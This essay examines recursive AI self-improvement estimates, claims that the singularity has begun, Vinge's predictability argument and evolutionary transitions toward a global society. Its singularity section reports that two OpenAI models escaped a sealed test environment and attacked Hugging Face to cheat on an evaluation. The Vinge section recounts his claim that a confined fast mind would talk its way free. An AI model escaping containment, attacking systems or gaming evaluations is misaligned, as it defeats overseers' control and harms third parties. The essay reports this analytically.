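Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts they would then improve fast enough, and for long enough, to far surpass it. Rapid growth usually ends, so he thinks anyone who expects it to continue across many orders of magnitude needs very strong evidence.

Part of Thorstad's case is that researchers make the easier discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. He argues that machines would face the same difficulty as people, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

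In the equation, this means that b is below 1. A runaway requires only that a + b is above 1, and the Moore's law figures meet that condition. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of performance. Economists call this ratio the returns to research. It equals a/(1 − b), which is above 1 whenever a + b is. If the number of chip designers had grown as fast as chip performance, progress would have accelerated, even though each improvement took more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same general point, that progress can speed up in calendar time while improvements get harder, if the amount of work grows fast enough.

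Thorstad's examples therefore show that returns differ greatly between fields, not that a runaway is impossible. Drug research would have far lower returns than chips, and Roodman's estimate of −3 for b in the American economy would give returns of at most a quarter. The returns for AI software have to be estimated separately.

Another of his reasons for doubt is that bottlenecks limit research just as they limit automation in the wider economy. In AI research, the bottleneck could be computing for experiments. By one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of released models, and the rest went to experiments. If every new idea needs a test on scarce chips, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to estimate how far extra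 labour can make up for a lack of computing, but their results were inconclusive.

The software itself can also contain a bottleneck. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, total efficiency would only double. Growth would look explosive for a while and then stop. Better software may also depend on more hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that AI training methods improved faster at large scale (about 2.5 times a year) than at small scale (about 1.5 times). If new methods help mainly in bigger training runs, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon stop benefiting from them.

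Thorstad's remaining major argument is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains. The largest number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent, but few people would say they are.

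This objection depends on the scale of measurement. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. The equation avoids the problem by measuring how much research a system can do. A machine that needs ten times the computing for each modest gain in test scores could still take part in a runaway if those gains make it much more productive at research.

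Thorstad is more convincing about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom assumed that a system's research effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and that each gain gets easier as intelligence rises, which together put the exponent at 2. He based the second assumption on Moore's law, supposing that computers had kept doubling in capacity with roughly constant effort, but effort rose eighteenfold. Correcting this leaves room for an exponent above 1 but removes the support for Bostrom's figure of 2.

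### An estimate from 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt yet to quantify the loop. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The team asked whether AI progress could accelerate without growth in outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers or the computing power used for training. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it doesn't require anything to become infinite.

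The feedback loop has three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to the research effort. The strength of each link is the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three strengths is greater than 1.

One estimate of how strongly research effort improves algorithms compares their growth rates. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, measured by the computing needed to train a model to a given level. Research staff at leading companies and the computing available for experiments have also roughly tripled each year. Because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, the estimated returns to research are about 1.

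The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, was used to link algorithms to capability. Doubling effective computing, whether through more chips or better algorithms, adds about 4.5 points. This relation has held fairly steadily as models have grown.

The last link is the hardest to measure. They found almost no usable data on it, so they calculated how strong it would have to be. If doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, those points must at least double the research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

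They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI gave engineers any clear gain. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, employees reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. To meet the condition, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

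Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. They think employees overstated the gain, which would make the true figure even lower. METR's own 2026 survey of technical workers found reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only about 2% to 4% per point. Total research effort also rises less than engineers' productivity, because much of research consists of computing.

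The current figure could be higher than this estimate, because an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates of this that Cunningham and colleagues collected differ widely. The table shows what each would imply, with research effort still tripling every year.

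| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Returns to research | Gain in effort needed over the 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (basic training, small scale) | 0.4 | about 790× |
| 2.5× (basic training, largest scale) | 0.8 | 19× |
| 3× (basic training, used in the estimate) | 1.0 | 12× |
| 3.5× (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 9× |
| 10× (all stages, 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 3.2× |

The reported fourfold gain would be enough only in the last row. That row may be too generous, since research effort has probably been growing much faster than threefold in the period when algorithms improved tenfold a year. Still, reasonable readings of the evidence differ on whether the gain is enough.

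The estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold in the simpler equation. If AI did all the research, returns of exactly 1 would make a + b exactly 1 and produce steady exponential growth. The fixed supply of chips for experiments would reduce that sum somewhat. Ege Erdil and two colleagues, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, also studied the history of software. Both groups found that algorithmic progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration without further feedback, such as AI taking over research. This means that b is below 1 for software too, which nobody in the debate now seems to dispute. They disagree about a, and about how far machines can replace chips and people.

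### What AI companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies that build it. Cunningham and colleagues compile several of these companies' figures, along with METR's.

| Measure | Result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using Claude, April 2026 | about 4× | Anthropic's staff, about themselves |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8× | Anthropic |
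| AI research decisions in which Claude beat human researchers | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal AI coding, first half of 2026 | 100× | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain among technical workers, 2026 | 1.4–2× | Workers, about themselves, in METR's survey |

Self-reported gains are unreliable, and a METR experiment with early-2025 tools found that AI made experienced programmers slower. AI makes code easy to produce, so an eightfold rise in lines of code can bring a much smaller rise in useful results. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that the company finds AI coding tools valuable enough to devote much more computing to them. But the share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, so it may still be small.

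The comparison of research decisions comes closest to what the equation requires, since choosing the next experiment is part of the work that has so far needed people. A 64% success rate is clearly better than chance, but it measures single decisions, not whole projects. In company reports, models generally outperform people who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. In outside studies, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly, but four attempts at fully autonomous research revealed weaknesses in judgement and execution.

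If AI is much better at tasks with quick, checkable results, the loop could speed up progress in coding and mathematics without doing the same for medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues think that such a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. Chalmers had a similar worry, that gains in one ability may not carry over to others. But a system that only optimises test scores might also discover a much better way of learning, which would help everywhere.

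According to Axios's summary, AI leaders say that machines have begun to accelerate their own evolution. Judging by the companies' figures, this is probably true to some extent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes AI assistance with AI development from full recursive self-improvement, which it treats as uncertain. *From Grind to Grasp* sets a test for the full process. A system must help build a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and the gain must continue from one successor to the next. The figures in the table don't measure whether this is happening.

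Forecasts vary as widely as the estimates. In a 2025 METR pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (chips and algorithms together) would speed up threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. These forecasts are for different events, because an AI system could build its successor without any acceleration if successors took as long to build as before, or if chips limited progress.

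People may also choose not to build self-improving machines. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was lack of motivation, either because people wouldn't want to build such systems or because governments would stop them. He added that a machine intelligent enough to build its successor might see that doing so was against its own interests. So far, opposition has focused on data centres, and local resistance in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition could directly slow the self-improvement loop if software progress depends on more computing, as the evidence on training methods suggests it may.

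## The limit to prediction, and claims that the singularity has begun

If machines took over the design of machines, people would lose their lead in research, and minds better than human ones would make the important decisions. People might then no longer be able to forecast what came next. Vinge built his idea of the singularity around this loss of foresight. Since 2025 several technology executives have announced that the singularity has begun, but most of them mean something milder than Vinge did.

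### Vinge's wall

Vinge drew his main analogy from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected superhuman minds to be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. He thought people would then have to discard their old models, and he reported science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

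He stated this conclusion without proving it. Yudkowsky attributed the usual argument for it to the event horizon school. A novice who could predict every move a chess master would make could play as well as the master by making those moves. Novices can't play that well, so they can't predict all the master's moves. By the same reasoning, anyone who could predict every choice of a superhuman mind would be as intelligent as that mind, so people could not forecast events that such minds control.

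Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. A "strongly" superhuman mind thinks in a qualitatively better way. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. He thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak kind.

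### What a weaker mind can still predict

The chess argument is valid for moves, but the result of a game is much easier to predict. A wider gap in skill makes the result more certain, even though it makes the stronger player's moves harder to predict. On the standard rating scale, a grandmaster rated 1,600 points above a beginner is a 10,000-to-1 favourite, so the beginner can be almost certain of losing without being able to guess the grandmaster's next move.

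A beginner can predict that a chess grandmaster will win because the beginner knows the grandmaster wants to win. The prediction fails if the grandmaster is giving a lesson and wants the pupil to win. People who didn't know a superhuman mind's aims would likewise lose much of their ability to predict results. If several such minds competed, people might not be able to predict the winner even if they knew every mind's aims. People could still make some forecasts, because almost any aim takes energy, materials and time.

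Vinge made a forecast of this kind himself. He argued that a mind confined to a computer would find a way out if it thought a million times faster than its keepers. He couldn't say what "helpful advice" it would use to free itself, but he inferred from its aim and its speed that it would succeed.

Physics constrains any mind, however intelligent. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the world. To a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, that delay would feel like more than a minute, so fast minds would need to be close to each other to work together. Hanson reasons this way throughout *The Age of Em* (2016), a detailed forecast of a world beyond Vinge's wall. An "em" is an emulation of a particular human brain. In the forecast, engineers scan the brain, model how its cells exchange signals, and run the model on a computer, where it thinks and behaves as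 the original person would.

Hanson adds this one technology to the world and works out the consequences from standard economics, physics and social science. Copying a good worker becomes cheap, so employers can have as many copies as they want. If running a copy costs a dollar an hour, competition among copies pushes the wage down towards a dollar. This is the Malthusian assumption of Kremer's population model, with computers in place of farmland. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a small number of very productive people. He expects them to run at roughly a thousand times human speed and live in a few dense cities. Their economy doubles every month or so, and ordinary people live on their investments. He thinks the era might last only a year or two before something stranger replaces it.

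The book shows that a large population of very fast minds need not put the future beyond all forecasting, but it's weaker evidence against Vinge than it looks. Ems think as people do, so Hanson can use what social scientists know about people, and his subject is weak superhumanity at most. Someone forecasting the behavior of strongly superhuman minds would have only physics, scarcity and guesses about their aims. Nobody can check Hanson's forecast, either, and the world he describes may never arrive, because engineers built capable language models before anyone had emulated a human brain. Even careful reasoning about consequences depends on guessing which technology will come first.

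People would have less foresight after superhuman minds appeared. They would be bad at predicting particular inventions and strategies, but they could still rely on limits of energy, distance and cost, and they could predict some results if they knew what the new minds wanted.

### Announcements that it has begun

A claim that the singularity has begun can mean that change is accelerating, that people can no longer foresee what comes next, or that an intelligence explosion is under way, and different evidence would refute each claim. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He used Vinge's image of an event horizon without adopting Vinge's doubts about prediction. He forecast AI systems that could reach novel insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027, and he expected people in the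 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but distinguished it from a system rewriting its own code without help.

Altman was describing accelerating change along a smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Like Kurzweil's curve, it gives no reason to date the takeoff to 2025 rather than 1925. His claim would be false if technical progress stopped speeding up. Critics mostly objected on other grounds. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

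Altman went further in a July 2026 interview, saying that we are in the singularity. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as adding, "This is the moment." A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in order to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances that included the attack. He had already written in January that the singularity had been reached, according to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. Without a definition of the singularity, a one-line post like Musk's reply can't be true or false in any useful sense.

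Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called Musk's January claim "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), an unofficial summary of an interview. In May he told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The two remarks are consistent, since the metaphor places the singularity in the future. But he later made his position less clear by explaining that, to him, "singularity" means "the era that we're in", according to Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*.

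His forecasts are clearer. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports his view that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, could arrive within four years. At a Stanford event described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he expected it to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. This is again a claim about accelerating change. Hassabis said that people would not recognise the foothills until ten years later. He will have been wrong if no such machine exists by the mid-2030s and growth looks much as it does now.

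The payments company Stripe, run by the brothers Patrick and John Collison, told investors in a letter that the singularity had begun on 1 January 2026, according to Primack and Lawler's *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (2026). Patrick Collison had already opened a conference on 29 April by calling the day "day 119 of the singularity", according to Blaze Media's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). In the passage quoted in FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion*, the letter's signatories admitted that the term was fuzzy and said they had simply seen a large change in long-run trends, such as a huge rise in the rate at which people start new firms.

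This is the loosest form of accelerating change, and it doesn't require a superhuman machine. The claim would fail if the rate of new firm formation fell back to its old trend. Even a lasting rise might mean only that AI has made it cheaper to start a firm, and new firms can multiply without much growth in output. An AI boom also looks bigger in Stripe's data than it would in national statistics, because 88% of the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI firms use Stripe's services.

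Jack Clark of Anthropic offered the most evidence, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He described the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and said that convincing evidence of its beginning had appeared that year. He cited AI's part in proposed solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

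These examples show that AI can contribute to research at the frontier, but not that science as a whole has sped up, which Clark predicted for the coming years. He also acknowledged that in most countries research productivity has been falling for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. A reversal of that trend across many fields would support his prediction, and a continued fall into the 2030s would be strong evidence against it.

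Clark's economic scenario is modest by the standards of singularity forecasts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists modelled an extreme case in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. This implies growth of a little over 9% a year, which the United States has not sustained in modern peacetime but which is less than a third of the 30% that counts as explosive growth.

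Clark also does not claim that an intelligence explosion is under way. In May he put the chance of an AI system training its own successor by 2027 at only 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He also said that AI had not yet produced a change as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

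All these speakers have a financial interest in the claim, either as heads of AI companies or as suppliers to them. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega* reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Clark gave his lecture. These interests are a good reason to prefer tests that don't rely on the companies' own figures, though they don't make the claims false.

### The reply from Sydney

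Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter responded to Altman in a University of Sydney article in July 2026. In their reading of Vinge, the singularity requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. They argued that current AI does neither.

Their argument about self-improvement starts from how language models work. Training sets billions of numerical weights, which stay fixed while people use the model. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack, because its weights did not change. Making it smarter would take another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips. AI can help by generating training data or writing code, but only in a training run that people start.

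The description of fixed weights is accurate, but an intelligence explosion doesn't need a machine that rewrites itself. An animal's genes stay essentially the same throughout its life, yet species still evolve. If each generation of models did more of the work of training the next, progress could accelerate even if no model learned anything between prompts. A system can also keep written notes outside the model and read them later, which gives it a limited memory without changing its weights.

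The premise may not last, either. Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that continuous learning in AI "has not been cracked yet", and a solution would remove this part of the reply. The stronger part is that people still start each round of improvement, and that is the fact to monitor for the full version of Good's explosion.

Riemer and Peter also object that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people. AI does far better than people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. This is a good reason to distrust claims that machines surpassed humanity on a particular day. It is a weaker objection to Good's argument, which, as Chalmers showed, needs only an ability that can improve itself, such as programming.

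They add that the models have no goals except those people give them. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez, saying that a singularity would involve an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people gave them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. According to TVN24, Clark agrees that AI is still under human control, yet he says that the singularity has begun, so he uses the word differently from Jackson.

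### Vinge's symptoms and the record

All the dates in these announcements fall inside Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. He also expected automation to take over higher- and higher-level jobs along the way, until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work and mass technological unemployment arrived. Higher-level work is being automated in software, where Clark says that AI is now more capable and efficient than the vast majority of engineers. Mass unemployment has not followed, and officials at the meetings in Bangkok were still discussing job losses as a possibility.

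Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster and radical ones to become commonplace. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the original version of his essay, he guessed that new ideas, which once took decades to reach the wider culture, were now taking about eighteen months, though he allowed that his own imagination might be failing with age. The idea of the singularity has followed this pattern fairly well, if more slowly. FT Alphaville joked that a chief executive who talked about it would once have caused alarm, but now it appears in a letter to shareholders. But a word can become commonplace because it is fashionable, so its spread is poor evidence that the singularity is near.

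Vinge thought the singularity would probably surprise even the researchers involved. The attack on Hugging Face did surprise OpenAI, but Vinge expected the surprise to be a sudden leap in intelligence, and no such leap followed. Company reports of AI speeding up AI research are closer to what he had in mind, but those gains have come gradually.

He was just as specific about signs that no singularity was coming. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single nerve cells did far more computing than people assumed, in which case the computers of the day could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. At one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take about 66 years. If this minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware performance would level off in the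 early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work that further progress required. The world would have very powerful computers that never "woke up", and what looked like a golden age would also be the end of progress.

The performance of ordinary processors did level off at the time Vinge gave, but mainly because faster chips ran too hot, not because design work had become too hard to automate. The switch to graphics chips kept computing power growing, so the dead end he described did not happen, although a shortage of chips or electricity could still cause one.

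## Evolutionary transitions from cells to a global society

Advocates of the global brain claim that people across the planet may now be joining into a larger whole, as single cells once joined to form animals. This idea does not require a superhuman machine of the kind Vinge imagined. It does depend on whether the processes that joined cells into animals and insects into colonies could also join people.

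### Turchin's ladder of control

The Soviet physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin set out a general theory of such steps in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). He called each step a metasystem transition, in which several systems of the same kind join together and a new mechanism arises that controls them all. In an animal, for example, signals between cells influence when each one divides and what it becomes. Turchin added that the parts then tend to multiply and specialise, as animal cells did when they evolved into liver, blood and nerve cells.

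He saw the evolution of behaviour and thought as a ladder on which each new ability controls the one before it.

| New ability | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Position | A cell that swims |
| Simple reflex | Movement | A cell that swims away from a harmful chemical |
| Complex reflex | Simple reflexes | An animal whose nerves combine several signals before it reacts |
| Association | Complex reflexes | A dog that learns that a bell means food |
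| Thinking | Association | A person who imagines something that has not happened |
| Culture | Thinking | Scientists who check one another's ideas |

Culture joins separate people, and Turchin thought this step was still under way. The Principia Cybernetica Web, the website of a project he founded with Heylighen and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, compares language to a nervous system because it carries messages between people and lets them model the world. In *Towards a Theory of Meta-System Transitions*, Heylighen and Joslyn (1995) hoped the theory would help people anticipate the next level of organisation. Turchin expected people to connect their nervous systems directly, which would lead to "merging the souls of individual people into an Over-Soul".

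The first five steps in the table are weak evidence that the sixth can be completed. In *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, Heylighen and the American social scientist Donald Campbell (1995) pointed out that steps such as learning and rational thought joined parts that already depended on a single organism. A nerve cell gains nothing by harming a muscle in the same body, but people are similar and need the same things, so each can gain at the others' expense.

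The engineer William Powers, who developed a theory of control in living things, denied that societies have control systems, since a society has no single goal and no perceptions of its own. Heylighen and Campbell took a middle position. They defined social control as any constraint that makes people act more for the group's benefit than they otherwise would. Such constraints include speed limits, which are much simpler than a nervous system.

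### What biologists count as a major transition

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed the major steps in the history of life. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells merged into complex ones, single cells formed animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. In each of these cases, units that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The list ends with human societies and language.

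Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, explain that the term "evolutionary transition" covers both the appearance of a new kind of individual, such as an animal made of cells, and the appearance of a new way to pass on information. The two often occur together. Language was clearly a new way to pass on information, but biologists disagree about whether it also produced a new kind of individual, which a global organism would require.

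Biologists usually look for three conditions before accepting that a new individual has formed: shared reproduction, division of labour and suppression of conflict. The table compares an animal, a beehive and a human society.

| Condition | Cells in an animal | Bees in a hive | People in a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reproduction | Only eggs and sperm start new animals | The queen lays nearly all the eggs, and the hive produces new hives | Most adults can have children, and societies rarely produce new societies |
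| Division of labour | Lasting differences in the cells themselves | Queens and workers have different bodies | Extensive, but mostly learned and reversible |
| Suppression of conflict | Nearly all the cells share the same genes | Workers eat one another's eggs | Custom, law, police and markets |

Even successful transitions leave some conflict. Cancer cells multiply at the expense of the body, and worker bees that lose their queen start competing to reproduce. Transitions are also difficult to complete. Heylighen and Campbell cite the biologist Leo Buss, who found that 17 of 23 groups of single-celled organisms had produced multicellular forms. Only three of these, the plants, the fungi and the animals, had evolved specialised cells in more than a handful of species.

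### The free-rider problem in numbers

Conflict is hard to suppress because free riders do better than the cooperators around them. Suppose one group of 100 has 80 cooperators and another has 20. Each member's fitness (the average number of offspring it leaves) is 1 plus the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.1 if it cooperates. Offspring behave like their parents. In the first group, cooperators have a fitness of 1.7 and free riders 1.8. In the second, the figures are 1.1 and 1.2.

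| | Cooperators and free riders at the start | After one generation | Cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperative group | 80 and 20 | 136 and 36 | 80% → 79.1% |
| Mostly selfish group | 20 and 80 | 22 and 96 | 20% → 18.6% |
| Both groups together | 100 and 100 | 158 and 132 | 50% → 54.5% |
| One group of 200 | 100 and 100 | 140 and 150 | 50% → 48.3% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises in the whole population because the more cooperative group grows much faster. The average cooperator belongs to a group that is 68% cooperative, while the average free rider's group is only 32% cooperative. This 36-point gap outweighs the cost of cooperating, which is equivalent to 10 points. In a single group, everybody has the same neighbours, so there is no gap to offset the cost. If the two groups had started with about 66 and 34 cooperators, the benefit of having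 more cooperative neighbours would have equalled the cost.

If the groups stay separate, the cooperators' share of the total peaks at about 69% after seven generations and then falls, because free riders keep spreading inside the cooperative group too. Randomly reshuffling everyone into new groups of 100 would not help either. The average cooperator's group would then have only one percentage point more cooperators than the average free rider's, and the difference would be the cooperator itself. Cooperation lasts only if groups keep differing from one another or something holds free riders back within each group. Growing from a single egg solves the problem almost completely for an animal, since all its cells start with the same genes.

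Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, reports an experiment that shows the same conflict in bacteria. Two strains differed only in whether they glowed red or green, and an even mixture looked yellow. His colleagues grew mixtures in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and used each of the others to start two new ones, from about 100 cells apiece. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every community within 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities, both strains survived. Selection among communities then outweighed selection among cells, but only because the experimenters imposed it.

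### The one-Earth objection

The world as a whole resembles the single group of 200. Earth has no rival planets, so natural selection between planets cannot build a global organism, while selection on Earth favours free riders. Heylighen and Campbell raised this objection themselves, against Turchin's expectation that nations would inevitably unite under a world government. City-states and nations had competitors, and less effective ones could disappear, but Heylighen and Campbell saw no such competition at the global level.

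Competition between groups also produces hostility between them. Campbell and the anthropologist Robert LeVine had surveyed theories of group conflict and found that the most widely shared idea was that an outside threat creates solidarity within a group. A world society would have no outsiders to unite against. Existing large societies owe some of their unity to having enemies, so they may be a poor guide to whether a global one can form.

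Worldwide cooperation may still be possible despite this objection, because people can plan and can copy institutions that have worked on a smaller scale. The Principia Cybernetica Web similarly describes conscious human effort as a new mechanism of evolution that takes over from natural selection. But cells and ants did not plan their transitions, so if the global transition depends on planning, the earlier ones are no longer evidence that it will happen.

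### Conformity

Three proposals explain how cooperation could spread without rival planets. Heylighen and Campbell's own proposal starts from the human tendency to copy the majority, which the theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had modelled. Free riders are usually in the minority, so they come under pressure to conform. This pressure makes members of each group more alike while differences between groups persist, so groups with more cooperative rules can replace the others.

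The effect is strong in the earlier example. Suppose that after each generation every young member asks three randomly chosen group members and copies the majority. In the mostly cooperative group, cooperators then rise from 79% to 89% instead of slowly declining. In the mostly selfish group, they fall from 19% to 9%. Conformity can even keep a single worldwide group cooperative if at least about 55% of its members cooperate at the start. Below that level, it makes cooperation disappear faster.

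Conformity partly answers the one-Earth objection, because it can preserve existing cooperation without outside competition. It does not explain how the world would first get above the threshold, and it would preserve a harmful custom just as well. Heylighen later argued that cooperation will expand as communication spreads across the globe. But if everyone copies everyone else, groups stop differing, and selection between them can no longer favor better rules.

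Heylighen and Campbell thought that, besides conformity, large societies need people to watch one another, hold moral beliefs that work when nobody is watching, obey laws and trade in markets. These four methods all have limits. Neighbours can monitor only people they know, moral beliefs diverge in large populations, the police can't follow every citizen, and markets need laws to enforce contracts. Of the four, only markets operate on anything like a world scale, and they saw no straightforward path to world integration.

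### Rulers who profit from cooperation

The Australian evolutionist John Stewart proposed another mechanism in *Evolution's Arrow* (2000), which Heylighen summarises. A warlord may seize a community to exploit it, but he gains more if it prospers. He therefore has reason to protect it from attack, settle its disputes and punish free riders. Over time, a selfish ruler can become an efficient manager, and his successors can develop police, courts and government.

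This explains how people could submit to control they had never chosen, and it doesn't require free riders to reform. But the ruler's interests only partly match the community's. A ruler who takes half of everything people produce receives half of any increase, so a road that costs 1 unit must add more than 2 to output before he profits from building it. Heylighen and Campbell noted that a coordinator helps a group so much that the group can remain better off even when its leaders take a great deal for themselves. They gave the Soviet elite's special shops and university places as an example.

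Stewart's argument also weakens at the world level. In his example, the warlord looks after his community partly because rival warlords would otherwise push him aside. A world ruler would have no rivals, and people would have no other country to move to. He might still gain from governing well, but nothing would remove him if he misjudged his interests or preferred a larger share of a poorer world.

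### Exchange that benefits everyone

In *Non-Zero* (2000), the American writer Robert Wright argued that over the course of history, competition increasingly turns into exchange that benefits both sides. Economists call such exchange positive-sum because the gains exceed the losses, as when a fishing village trades with a farming one. Writing, money and law make exchange possible among more people over longer distances. Wright's argument is the best of the three replies to the one-Earth objection, because two traders can both profit whether or not there are other planets, and their success encourages others to trade.

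However, a positive-sum situation can still reward free riders. In the mostly cooperative group of 100, one more cooperator adds 0.01 to the fitness of every member, a total gain of 1, but gives up 0.1 of its own. Because it gets back only 0.01, it would be better off as a free rider. Clean air and a stable climate present similar problems. Trade can grow for centuries without solving such problems, and the extra production may make them worse.

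Two environmental treaties show both possibilities. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer and penalized free riders by restricting its members' trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations ratified it, and the world has stopped making nearly all of these chemicals. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own climate target and has no penalties, and the United States has left it twice. World cooperation without a rival planet is therefore possible, but the Montreal Protocol dealt with a few industries that could switch to substitutes, and ending the use of fossil fuels is a much larger task.

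### Evidence that people are in a transition

Valentin Turchin's son Peter helped to found Seshat, a databank of systematic measurements of past societies. In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over 10,000 years. They grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of government, infrastructure, writing and money. A single scale of complexity accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between societies. Societies with large populations, for example, usually also had more layers of officials and more developed writing.

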